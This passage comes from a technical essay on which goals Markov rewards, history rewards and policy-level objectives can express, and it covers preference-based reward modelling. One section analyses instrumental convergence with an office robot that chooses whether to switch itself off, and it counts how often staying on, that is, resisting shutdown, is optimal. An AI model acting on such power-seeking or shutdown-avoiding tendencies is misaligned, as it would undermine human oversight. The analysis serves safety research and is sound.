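where h·t is the history h with t added at the end. This works whatever order, count or deadline the manager cares about. But because the reward can depend on the complete record, Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it.

A Markov reward r(t) needs a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same transition t comes before each of two possible futures, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

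u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Putting t first can shrink or preserve the difference between the two futures, but it cannot enlarge or reverse it. The factor γ(t) acts as a discount and can vary between transitions. For example, a coin toss might decide which of two histories the agent will experience, where one of the two has to begin with an extra step t. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom means that the agent doesn't care which history gets the extra step, even if it likes one history far more than the other.

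To see why this gives a Markov reward, let B be the empty history, with utility 0. The equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). If we call u(t) the reward r(t), this is the ordinary discounted return, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a Markov reward of this kind exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

Now suppose the manager wants exactly one coffee. Let c be the transition in which the robot delivers a coffee, and let every delivery look the same to the reward function. The manager wants u(c) = 1 and u(cc) = 0. But the formula gives

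u(cc) = r(c) + γ(c)u(c) = 1 + γ(c),

which is at least 1. A second coffee can add value or make no difference, but it can't spoil the first.

"At least one coffee" is possible because setting γ(c) to 0 makes everything after the first delivery irrelevant, so one coffee and five coffees both have utility 1. "Exactly one" would remain impossible even with a negative factor. With γ(c) = −1, two coffees would have utility 0 as intended, but three would have utility 1 − 0 = 1.

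The history reward can express this task by giving 1 for the first coffee, −1 for the second and 0 for any after that. A Markov reward can give the same values if the robot's observation shows how many cups are on the desk, because a delivery to an empty desk is then a different transition from a delivery to a desk with a cup on it.

The two-room task breaks the fifth axiom as well. The manager prefers mopping the hall to sweeping it if the kitchen was swept, but prefers sweeping the hall if the kitchen was mopped. A factor between 0 and 1 can't keep the sign of a difference in one case and flip it in the other.

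### When the past may matter

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result a year earlier for environments in which the agent sees the state. Their central axiom, memorylessness, states that the past should not affect how two futures compare once the present state is known. Together with the four classical axioms, it gives each transition two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that comes later:

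u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where τ is the rest of the trajectory. Unlike the discount in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the multiplier may be larger than 1.

Memorylessness also allows odd rankings. In one of their examples, an agent passes through a junction and has a better and a worse option both before and after it. Taking both better options isn't guaranteed to beat taking both worse ones. Suppose the better first option has reward 1 and multiplier 10, and the worse one has reward 0 and multiplier 1. If the options after the junction are worth −1 and −2, the two better options together give 1 − 10 = −9, while the two worse ones give −2.

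A stronger axiom, additivity, removes the multiplier and leaves a plain sum of rewards, so joining two better parts always makes a better whole. Path-obliviousness is stronger still and reduces the sum to the difference between the values of the last and first states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate path-obliviousness with sports. Only the result counts in chess or freestyle swimming, whereas judges in figure skating or diving score how the athlete performs.

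Designers can use memorylessness to check whether a task needs a reward over histories. If two pasts lead to the same state, and which of two continuations is better depends on the past, no Markov reward on that state can express the preference.

"Sweep each room before mopping it", for example, fails this check unless the state records which rooms have been swept. "Clean every dirty floor" passes as long as the state shows the dirt. "Don't mop a floor twice in one evening" fails if the floor has time to dry, unless the state includes the time of the last mopping. The reward function must therefore receive any relevant facts about the past. A history always contains them if the robot observed them, but adding a few variables to the state is often enough.

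History rewards have this fairly modest role only when the designer knows which facts matter. One count is enough for the coffee, but it may be impossible to list in advance the facts relevant to a complaint such as "the robot was inconsiderate tonight". A reward function that takes the whole record has a clearer advantage in that case.

### Rewards as sentences

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, interpret these results by comparing a reward function to a sentence. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. Similarly, two reward functions can contain different numbers but express the same preferences over policies, which Abel and Ho take to be the meaning. For example, doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own.

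Reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning, can easily change the task by accident. For example, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours might motivate herself with a reward whenever she runs faster than the day before. Her best plan is now to alternate slow and fast days, collecting the reward repeatedly. To prevent this, she also has to penalise slower days so that the gains and losses cancel. In general, the extra rewards are safe if they equal the change in some quantity from one state to the next.

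On this reading, the theorems are about how much one particular language for goals can express. Abel and Ho list others, including temporal logic, constraints and risk-sensitive objectives, and rate many of them as more expressive than Markov reward. But Markov rewards work well with dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by repeatedly looking one step ahead. A more expressive language may be harder to compute with.

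The results don't predict which goals an agent will acquire in training. The 2021 paper sets aside the effect of rewards on learning and considers only whether they put the values in the right order. The results also don't show that Markov rewards fail in every environment. In their informal summary of Theorem 4.1, Abel and Ho claim that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express, but the original theorem is only that some environments have such a set. The stronger claim is false for an environment with a single state, where a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest can express any set.

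The axioms also exclude some goals that people might hold. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point to values that seem impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice. Completeness requires either a preference or indifference between any two options. They also note that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. A reward over histories doesn't help with these goals, because it exists only if the preferences satisfy the first four axioms.

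### When any behaviour is optimal

Allowing rewards over whole histories makes it harder to predict what an agent will do, because every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility on histories that include actions. For any deterministic policy π, even a pointless one such as turning in circles, we can define the utility of a history as 1 if every action in it is the one π would have taken, and 0 otherwise. Then π always earns 1, and no policy can earn more.

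The utility can also account for what the robot would do after a mistake, which an observer might never see. Instead of being all or nothing, it can add one discounted point for each action that matches π, so that returning to π after a mistake is still the best way to continue.

Rohin Shah used this fact to dispute a common inference from coherence arguments, that advanced AI will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Coherence arguments hold that an agent which avoids certain self-defeating choices, such as paying without limit for nothing, acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises Shah's reply that any behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent's utility function might rate exactly that history above all others. For example, a broken robot that twitches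 is also maximising some utility function.

We therefore can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility over histories, but we sometimes can if we know that its reward belongs to a narrower class. In the blue-block room, the designer couldn't make gathering the only best plan with any reward on single images. For the same reason, if we learn that a robot there is maximising such a reward and isn't indifferent between the three plans, we can predict that it won't gather the blocks.

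Critics of Shah mostly accepted the logic but disputed how much follows from it. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called the argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence still pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior. Any such push requires an extra assumption about which utility functions agents are likely to have, because merely having a utility function is compatible with any behavior.

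### Which utilities favour keeping power?

Turner's later work shows how much the choice of input to the utility function matters. He studied instrumental convergence, which Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes roughly as the idea that many different agents will pursue power because they find it useful for their goals. Turner and his co-authors proved that in certain kinds of environment, the optimal policy for most reward functions on states keeps options open. In Pac-Man, for example, this means avoiding the ghosts, because a dead Pac-Man can't reach any other outcome.

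His method compares a utility function with its permuted variants, which assign the same numbers to the possible outcomes in a different order. In a small office example, a robot first decides whether to switch itself off. If it stays on, it makes two moves, each to the kitchen or the hall, and sees which room it is in. If it is off, its camera stays dark and its commands have no effect, although the record still includes them. Each possible outcome has a different utility, and the robot chooses the outcome with the highest.

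| Utility depends on | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Share of permutations in which staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The observation history | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The action-observation history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

If utility depends on the final state, the robot can end up off, in the kitchen or in the hall, and one of the two rooms has the highest utility in two thirds of the permutations. If it depends on the observation history instead, staying on leads to four possible sequences of rooms, while switching off leads to one sequence of dark observations. This ratio grows with the number of moves, from 4 to 1 after two moves to 1,024 to 1 after ten.

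When actions are part of the history, the imbalance disappears. A switched-off robot still has four possible command sequences. The commands do nothing, but each sequence counts as a separate outcome. The robot therefore has as many possible histories as one that stays on, and a random utility is equally likely to favour either. Turner shows more generally that instrumental convergence vanishes for utilities over action-observation histories. Such utilities can reward any sequence of actions, which is also why circling all evening could be optimal.

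Adding history to the utility therefore doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken the tendency to stay on. In this example, the tendency is stronger when the utility depends on observation histories instead of states, but it disappears when the histories also include actions.

These fractions treat every permutation as equally likely, but real objectives are not equally likely. Most permuted utilities follow no simple rule and give one history a high value and a nearly identical history a low one. Turner himself made this point about practical objectives. Designers reward outcomes such as eating dots, scoring a touchdown or solving a Rubik's cube, and they have no practical way to grade exact histories one by one. Simple rewards like these usually offer repeated chances to earn more, which an agent can use if it remains in control.

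However, a simple utility doesn't always lead a robot to seek power. "Turn left at every step" is one of the shortest utilities over action histories, and it gives the robot no reason to acquire anything. Comparable utilities over states are harder to think of, apart from one that gives the highest value to being switched off. More importantly, designers usually want something to happen in the world and don't care which commands bring it about. A utility that ignores the commands gives the same number to all four histories of the switched-off robot, so they count as a single outcome again, and the odds in the office example return to four to one in favour of staying on.

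## What can be expressed only by grading the policy?

A reward over histories can depend on order, counts and deadlines, but it still scores one history at a time. A policy's score is then an average over the histories it might produce:

J(π) = Σ P(h | π) u(h)

Here P(h | π) is the probability that policy π produces history h, and u(h) is the score of that history. Since u(h) doesn't change with the policy, J is linear in the probabilities. Suppose policy A averages 6 and policy B averages 10. If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start of the evening to choose between them, it will average 8. A biased coin would move the average closer to 6 or to 10, but a random mixture of two policies never scores above the better one.

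### Each room half the time

Suppose the robot only has time to clean one room per evening. The manager wants it to enter the kitchen half the time and the hall half the time. Let p be the probability that it enters the kitchen. An evening in the kitchen has score a and an evening in the hall has score b, so

J = pa + (1 − p)b.

The best robot always enters the kitchen if a is larger than b, and always enters the hall if b is larger. If they are equal, every value of p is equally good. No choice of scores therefore makes p = ½ the only optimum. It is the only optimum under the policy-level objective J(π) = −(p − ½)², which gives 0 to the even mixture and −¼ to a robot that always enters the same room.

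This changes if the graded record covers more than one evening. Let the robot choose afresh each evening with the same p, and let the manager score a record of N evenings as −(k/N − ½)², where k is the number of evenings in the kitchen. The average score is

−(1 − 1/N)(p − ½)² − 1/(4N).

When N = 1, the first term disappears and every p scores −¼, as linearity requires. With two or more evenings, p = ½ is the only optimum, so a history reward can express the task.

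However, a robot that remembers earlier evenings can do better by alternating between the rooms, which scores 0 whenever N is even. Alternating is fine if the manager only wants both rooms cleaned equally often, but it's useless if the goal is to keep a burglar from guessing where the robot will be. A longer record can't fix this, because some plan without randomness is always among the best under a history reward.

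### Risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. The usual way to model this is to apply a concave function f, which flattens as the return grows, before taking the average:

J(π) = E[f(G)]

If f is the square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't express this kind of preference in general. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Exceptions exist when the environment makes many histories impossible, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail to exploit them.

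A history reward handles the example easily, with u(h) = √G(h). So this kind of risk aversion does not require grading the policy. A penalty on variance does:

J(π) = E[G] − λVar(G)

Let λ be 0.2. A robot that always earns 0 scores 0, and one that always earns 10 scores 10. A robot that earns 10 with 25% probability and otherwise earns 0 has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 18.75, so it scores 2.5 − 0.2 × 18.75 = −1.25. This is lower than the score of either policy it mixes, which would be impossible if a policy's score were an average of the scores of its histories. It is also a reason to distrust the objective, since the manager would choose a certain 0 over a 25% chance of 10 with no risk of earning less than 0.

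### Several objectives

Suppose a ranking of policies is based on their average returns under k separate rewards, R₁, …, Rₖ. Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 1) that a Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ, does. They compare this to John Harsanyi's theorem in social choice theory, which derives a group's utility as a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

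Apart from degenerate cases, the result rules out maximising the worst of the averages, giving one average strict priority over another, counting how many averages reach a threshold, and maximising one average while another stays above a limit. In the two-room example, with one reward for each room, maximising the worst average means maximising min(J₁, J₂) = min(p, 1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. A weighted sum of J₁ and J₂ is linear in p, and so is the expected value of any history reward, so neither can have its only maximum at p = ½.

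Moving the minimum inside the average gives E[min(G₁, G₂)], which can be expressed as a reward over histories but sets a different goal. The robot that tosses a coin scores 0, because it neglects one room every evening. To score well, it would have to divide each evening between the rooms. A designer with several objectives has to decide whether every evening must be balanced or only the long-run average.

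Limits on averages also require grading the policy. Suppose a fast policy cleans ten rooms a month with two breakages, a careful one cleans six with none, and the manager allows an average of one breakage a month. If these are the only two policies available, the best plan is to mix them evenly, which averages eight rooms and one breakage. Suppose the designer instead rewards each room cleaned and subtracts a penalty for each breakage. With a penalty of two rooms, the fast policy scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the careful one also scores 6, so every mixture ties. A higher penalty makes the careful policy score highest and a lower one makes the fast policy score highest, so no penalty makes the even mixture the only best choice.

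### Where the robot spends its time

In the previous section, we wrote a policy's value as a weighted sum of rewards, with weights for how often the policy takes each action in each state. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a version of these weights that adds up to 1, called the occupancy measure:

λ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Reinforcement learning with general utilities replaces the weighted sum with any function f(λ). It is called convex or concave-utility reinforcement learning when f is concave, meaning that a mixture always scores at least the weighted average of its parts' scores.

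A common example is spreading visits over as many states as possible by maximising the entropy −Σ λ(s) ln λ(s), where λ(s) is the share of time spent in state s. With two rooms, an even split of time scores 0.69, a 90–10 split scores 0.33, and staying in one room scores 0.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can still help to optimise such an objective if we keep updating the reward. We can use the derivative of the entropy with respect to λ(s), which is −ln λ(s) − 1, as a temporary reward. If the robot spends 90% of its time in the kitchen, this reward is −0.89 in the kitchen and 1.30 in the hall, so a robot trained on it goes to the hall. Mixing a little of that new policy into the old one raises the entropy, and we then recalculate the reward. The process stops at an even split, where the reward is the same in both rooms.

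*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes earlier work that optimises exploration this way, through a sequence of reward-maximising policies. It also describes a game formulation in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the costs. In both, the reward values depend on the current policy's overall behaviour, so a reward defined on a single step includes information about the policy.

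*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that some researchers instead score the visits within a limited number of runs. The coin-tossing robot's visits have the highest possible entropy when averaged over evenings, but zero entropy on any one evening. If the manager scores each evening's visits and then averages the scores, the objective is a history reward again.

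### What the robot could have done

The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start state" is about what a robot can do, so the robot can obey it without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and express them with a reward R(s, a, τ), where τ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. For instance, the robot might get 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't get back to the start.

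In a single known environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and write an ordinary Markov reward that ranks policies the same way. But no single Markov reward does this in every environment, unless the dependence on τ doesn't really affect the ranking. Skalse and Abate think this matters because a designer usually wants to specify a task without first mapping the environment. They also suggest that telling a robot to avoid risky states as well as unsafe ones could make it more robust to errors in the simulator it was trained in.

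A history reward has the same problem. Suppose the storeroom door locks behind the robot in one office and opens freely in another. If the robot goes in and never tries the door, its records from the two offices can be identical. Even a grader given the policy can't tell the two cases apart without information about how the door works.

### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 methods of specifying an objective. One method is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of methods and show the results in a diagram, with more expressive methods higher up. The table lists the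 methods along one path through the diagram, from bottom to top.

| What the designer specifies | A ranking that it cannot always express |
|---|---|
| A Markov reward | Policies that sweep one room and mop the other above those that don't |
| A function of the history | Policies that choose A at least half the time above the rest, with no other preferences |
| A function of the distribution over histories | One policy above another that differs only in states neither ever visits |
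| A function of the policy | Strict priority for one average return, with a second only breaking ties |
| A direct ranking of policies | None |

Linearity rules out the designer's preference in the second row. To favour A, a function of histories has to give A a higher score than B. But then always choosing A scores higher than choosing it half the time, and the designer wanted the two policies to tie.

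The limit in the fourth row is more surprising, because J(π) can be any function. To give the first average strict priority over the second, J would need a separate range of scores for each possible value of the first, so that it could rank policies within each range by the second. Each range would contain at least one rational number. There are uncountably many possible values but only countably many rational numbers, so there can't be a separate range for every value.

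Many of the 17 methods can't be ranked from least to most expressive. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express something that the other two can't, though a function of histories can express everything that all three can. Some of the equivalences in the diagram are impractical. For example, a nonlinear function of a single Markov return, E[f(G)], is as expressive as any function of histories. The proof uses rewards that give every infinite history a different return, which f then decodes, but a real computer couldn't store the returns precisely enough.

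The results cover policies that choose actions from the current state alone. If policies have memory, the order of the rows in the diagram can change. Suppose one robot randomly picks between sweeping the kitchen then mopping the hall, and mopping the kitchen then sweeping the hall. Another randomly picks between sweeping both rooms and mopping both. Each robot sweeps each room half the time and mops it half the time, so their occupancy measures are the same. A history reward for using different actions gives the first robot 1 and the second 0. A function of the occupancy measure has to score them equally, even though such functions are above history rewards in the diagram.

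Subramani and colleagues question how much designers gain above the second row. When only finitely many histories are possible and the designer cares only about how likely each one is, any ranking that a history reward can't express violates continuity or independence, two of the axioms for expected utility. For example, a manager violates independence by being indifferent between the kitchen and the hall but preferring a coin toss between the two to either one.

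For the variance penalty, this seems a good reason to change the objective. It is less convincing against the coin toss, which may have a purpose that one evening's record leaves out, such as keeping the burglar guessing. The designer could include the burglar in the history. The robot's choice would then affect what the burglar learns and does, and an ordinary history reward could penalise the theft. But this works only if the burglar responds to the robot's policy during the graded period. Otherwise the designer has to grade the probabilities directly.

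### Grading the best of several attempts

In practice, language models can be scored on a set of histories. Users often ask a model for several answers and keep the best. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) defines pass@k as a reward on a set of k answers, equal to 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. When answers can earn partial credit, the corresponding measure is max@k, the highest reward in the set. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) uses max@k for programming problems, where the reward comes from unit tests.

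If each independent answer to a problem is correct with probability q, the average pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For a single problem, this rises with q, so it ranks policies the same way the ordinary success rate does. The rankings can differ when the policy has to cover several possibilities.

For example, suppose someone has lost their keys, which are equally likely to be in the kitchen or the hall. Two copies of the robot each search one room, without communicating. Each enters the kitchen with probability p. The chance that at least one finds the keys is

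½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½[1 − p²] = ¾ − (p − ½)².

This is the objective from the two-room example, apart from the constant. A robot searching alone succeeds half the time whatever p is, so a reward on its history does not favour randomising. With two robots, the even mixture is the only optimum.

If the copies could coordinate, they would take one room each and always find the keys. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study a related advantage, which a single agent gains by making K attempts in a row and remembering the earlier ones. In their example, a safe action usually earns ½, and a risky one earns 1 with probability ¼. Suppose the safe action fails 10% of the time and the agent has two attempts. The best fixed plan is to try each action once, for an average best result of 0.5875. An agent that tries the safe action first, then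 switches to the risky one if it succeeded or repeats the safe one if it failed, averages 0.6075.

The gain from memory can provably be much larger, with a ratio of at least about 1.24 in some environments when K is large. The agent needs only its current state, the best return so far and the running total of the current attempt. Finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard, but a good approximation takes polynomial time. Learning a near-optimal policy also takes about K times as many samples as in ordinary reinforcement learning, because a rare success matters more when there are many chances to achieve it.

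When training scores a set of answers as a whole, it is unclear which answers deserve credit. *Poly-EPO* (2026) trains exploratory reasoning models with set reinforcement learning, which gives every answer in a set the same signal, the set's score minus a baseline. Training can then reinforce a bad answer just because it appeared beside a good one, a problem *RSPO* (2025) calls "hitchhiking". *SPIRAL* (2026) reduces this problem by scoring many subsets and crediting each answer with the average score of the subsets that contain it.

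Differentiating the pass@k objective, 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, gives k(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹, which is the weight it puts on improving a problem's success rate q. With k = 16, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 14, and one that it solves half the time gets 0.0005. As with entropy, the policy-level objective amounts to an ordinary reward with weights that depend on the current policy.

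However, optimising pass@k directly isn't always the best way to improve it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method, MaxRL, which combines signals from many values of k, with one that optimises a single chosen value. MaxRL did better at pass@16 even when the other method was optimising pass@16. It also beat ordinary reward training at pass@1.

### What the designer gives up

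Dynamic programming gives each state a fixed value, which works because the best choice in a state doesn't depend on what the policy does elsewhere. Under −(p − ½)², entering the kitchen is good only if the robot doesn't already enter it too often, so the kitchen has no fixed value. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that dynamic programming doesn't apply when the utility is nonlinear, though concave problems with convex constraints can still be solved.

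Policy gradients still work. If θ is an adjustable parameter of the policy, the chain rule gives dJ/dθ = −2(p − ½) dp/dθ, so a gradient step makes a robot with p = 0.7 more likely to go to the hall. But *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* points out that researchers have not tested such algorithms extensively on high-dimensional problems.

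The loss is smaller when the nonlinear function is inside the average. A robot maximising E[√G] mainly needs to know how much it has already earned. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running quantity of this kind to the state and proves that, under certain conditions, policies using the enlarged state do as well as those using the full history. One condition is roughly that improving each part of a gamble never makes the whole worse. The variance penalty fails this condition, because replacing a guaranteed 0 with a guaranteed 10 in a quarter of cases lowered the score.

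The grader also has to estimate p, because no single record contains it. Over ten evenings, a robot that is equally likely to make either visit splits them five and five only about a quarter of the time. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If the robot does something dangerous on one evening in a thousand, 97% of 30-evening records will contain no instance of it.

Watching the robot on ordinary evenings, however many, also can't show how it would act in situations that never come up, such as someone pressing its stop button halfway through mopping. An engineer who wants to grade that behavior has to stage the situation or inspect the policy itself. If the policy stores one probability per room, the engineer can read the numbers directly, but inspecting a large neural network requires working out what its internal computations do.

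## Do human preferences over trajectories yield a reward over trajectories?

In his argument against rewards on single observations, Turner made an exception for training from human preferences. People in this kind of training compare stretches of behaviour instead of single images, which makes the exception look reasonable, but the reward function need not take whole stretches as input. In the experiments that made the method well known, people watched clips, and the reward function was trained to score one step at a time.

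### From clips to a reward function

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or write a reward for it. They trained a reward model on a small number of human judgements, because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and a person would take far too long to score every step.

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, the system cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the resulting histories, and a person marks which clip is better, calls a tie or answers that they can't tell. In the third, the system refits the reward model r̂ to the comparisons collected so far.

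Fitting r̂ requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. The rule here is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)],

where S is the sum of the predicted rewards r̂(oₜ, aₜ) over all the steps of a clip. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the difference in points predicting who will win. If the rewards add up to 3 in one clip and 1 in the other, the first has an 88% chance of winning.

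The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. In this example it is 0.13 if the person picks the first clip and 2.13 if they pick the second. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. Training lowers the total loss over all comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and limits the effect of careless answers.

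On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. There was no ready-made reward function for a backflip, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

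Replacing clips with single frames on the robotics tasks hurt performance so much that getting the same results would have required significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison, but less per frame.

The judgements in this test were synthetic and favoured the clip with the higher sum of true rewards. The order of the steps does not affect a sum, so the result does not show that order or context matters to the judges. The clips probably helped because each comparison carried information about many steps. The evidence about context is more informal and comes from the researchers' finding that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare than single frames.

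### One number per step

The person judges the clip as a whole, but the formula models that judgement using a sum of separate rewards, one per step. Even in Atari, where r̂ took the last four images as input, a clip had 25 steps, so each reward depended on only part of the clip. Christiano and colleagues mention a reward on whole sequences in a footnote and suggest using a recurrent neural network for it, but their experiments didn't use one.

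They also asked for judgements that would suit a sum of per-step rewards. They told people to consider only what they saw in the clip and, for Atari, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. But one instruction concerned the clip as a whole. When a robot arm had to reach a dot, they told people to treat being near for a while and far for a while as worse than staying at a middling distance. A sum can express this if the reward is, for example, minus the squared distance. One step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 then give −4, while two steps at distance 1 give −2.

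Other preferences can't be represented by any sum of per-step rewards. Suppose the task is to sweep one room and mop the other, and let A be a step of sweeping and B a step of mopping. Judges who watch both steps prefer AB and BA to AA and BB. If A earns reward a and B earns reward b, AB beats AA only if a + b is larger than 2a, which means b is larger than a. But AB beats BB only if a is larger than b, so no values of a and b fit both preferences.

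The fitting procedure gives no warning of this contradiction. It returns the least bad compromise. Suppose half the comparisons involve AA and half involve BB. With d = b − a, the average loss is

½ ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + ½ ln(1 + eᵈ),

which is lowest at d = 0. The model then predicts every comparison at 50%, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. That is no better than guessing, even though the judges never disagree. More comparisons don't help. Telling the model which room the robot is in doesn't help either, because the two good evenings still add up to the same total as the two bad ones.

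An uneven set of comparisons gives a worse result. Early in training, the robot might sweep both rooms on most evenings, so that three quarters of the comparisons involve AA. The best fit is then d = ln 3, or about 1.1. This model predicts the judges' choice in 75% of comparisons, but it ranks BB highest, so a robot trained on it would mop both rooms every evening.

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training, with good reason. In Pong, a reward model trained only on early comparisons sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the volleys were very long. In the two-room task, however, new comparisons would mostly be between BB and the better evenings. They would raise *a* again, and the robot could switch from one mistake to the other.

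The same contradiction arises in the blue-block room, where people who watch the robot prefer gathering to both painting and doing nothing. As we saw, no reward on single images can rank gathering above both, so human comparisons don't solve this problem. Turner's exemption holds only if the reward function receives more than a single image, such as the history or an action that reveals the painting.

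In the two-room task, a reward over two steps of history is enough to fit the judges' choices. A reward of 3 when the second step differs from the first, and 0 otherwise, gives each of their choices a probability of 95% and reduces the loss to 0.05.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) changed the other half of the formula, the assumption that people compare sums of rewards. It proposed that people instead compare regret, which is how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its charger. A clip of two steps towards the charger and a clip of two steps away from it both add up to −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip has no regret and the second has a regret of 4, because each wrong step loses a point and adds another step to the way back.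 The regret formula therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a similar example and reports that regret is the better model of real human preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it makes the reward function simpler to learn. But the regret of a clip is also a sum of one number per step, each depending on the current state and action, so it fails on AB and BA in the same way as summed reward does.

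### Reward models with a memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, define a reward for each step, R(s, a, m), that depends on the state, the action and a running summary m, which the model updates after every step. The training data contain one score for each trajectory and none for individual steps. This is a multiple-instance learning problem, in which each label applies to a bag of items rather than to a single item. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, must learn both what to keep in the summary and how to score each step.

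In one of their tasks, the agent must fetch a key before a treasure gives any reward, but the state contains only the agent's position. A model that scored each step separately had a mean squared error of 7.76 in predicting a trajectory's score, while the three models with an LSTM had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The researchers also swapped some of the labels to imitate human error. On nearly all their measures, their best model outperformed the step-by-step model trained on perfect labels until at least 30% of its own labels were wrong.

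During training, the agent received the summary m as an extra observation. Agents without a summary performed poorly even with the correct reward, because they couldn't tell whether they already had the key. A program produced all the scores in these experiments, so the results show that a model can recover a history reward when one exists, but not that human judgements have this form.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on real human comparisons in *Preference Transformer*. Their model uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It computes a reward r̂ₜ for each step from everything up to that step in the clip, and a weight wₜ for the step from the entire clip. Choices again follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with S = Σ wₜr̂ₜ. The weights allow for a judge who cares mostly about a few decisive moments, such as a robot tipping over. The table shows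 average scores for agents trained on different rewards. The last three columns use the same human comparisons.

| Tasks | True task reward | Reward on one step | LSTM reward | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot-arm manipulation | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer's gains are large in the mazes, but the human judges were the researchers themselves, and access to history can't fully explain the gains. The LSTM reward also had access to history but did worse than the one-step reward on the manipulation tasks. Preference Transformer also did well with a scripted judge that only added up step rewards. Kim and colleagues suspect that its use of history produces rewards that are easier to learn from, which would help even when the goal doesn't depend on the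 past.

A double backflip is a cleaner test because the reward has to depend on how many times the simulated robot has already turned in the air. With 300 comparisons, the robot learned the flip with a reward from Preference Transformer but not with a one-step reward.

Preference Transformer models human choices with the weighted sum, but the agent trains on the grades r̂ₜ without the weights, which weakens the link between what people judged and what the agent pursued. Each grade also covers only as many past steps as there were in a clip. The reward therefore depends on a long window of steps, but it cannot capture a preference about what happened ten minutes ago.

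### The judge's state of mind

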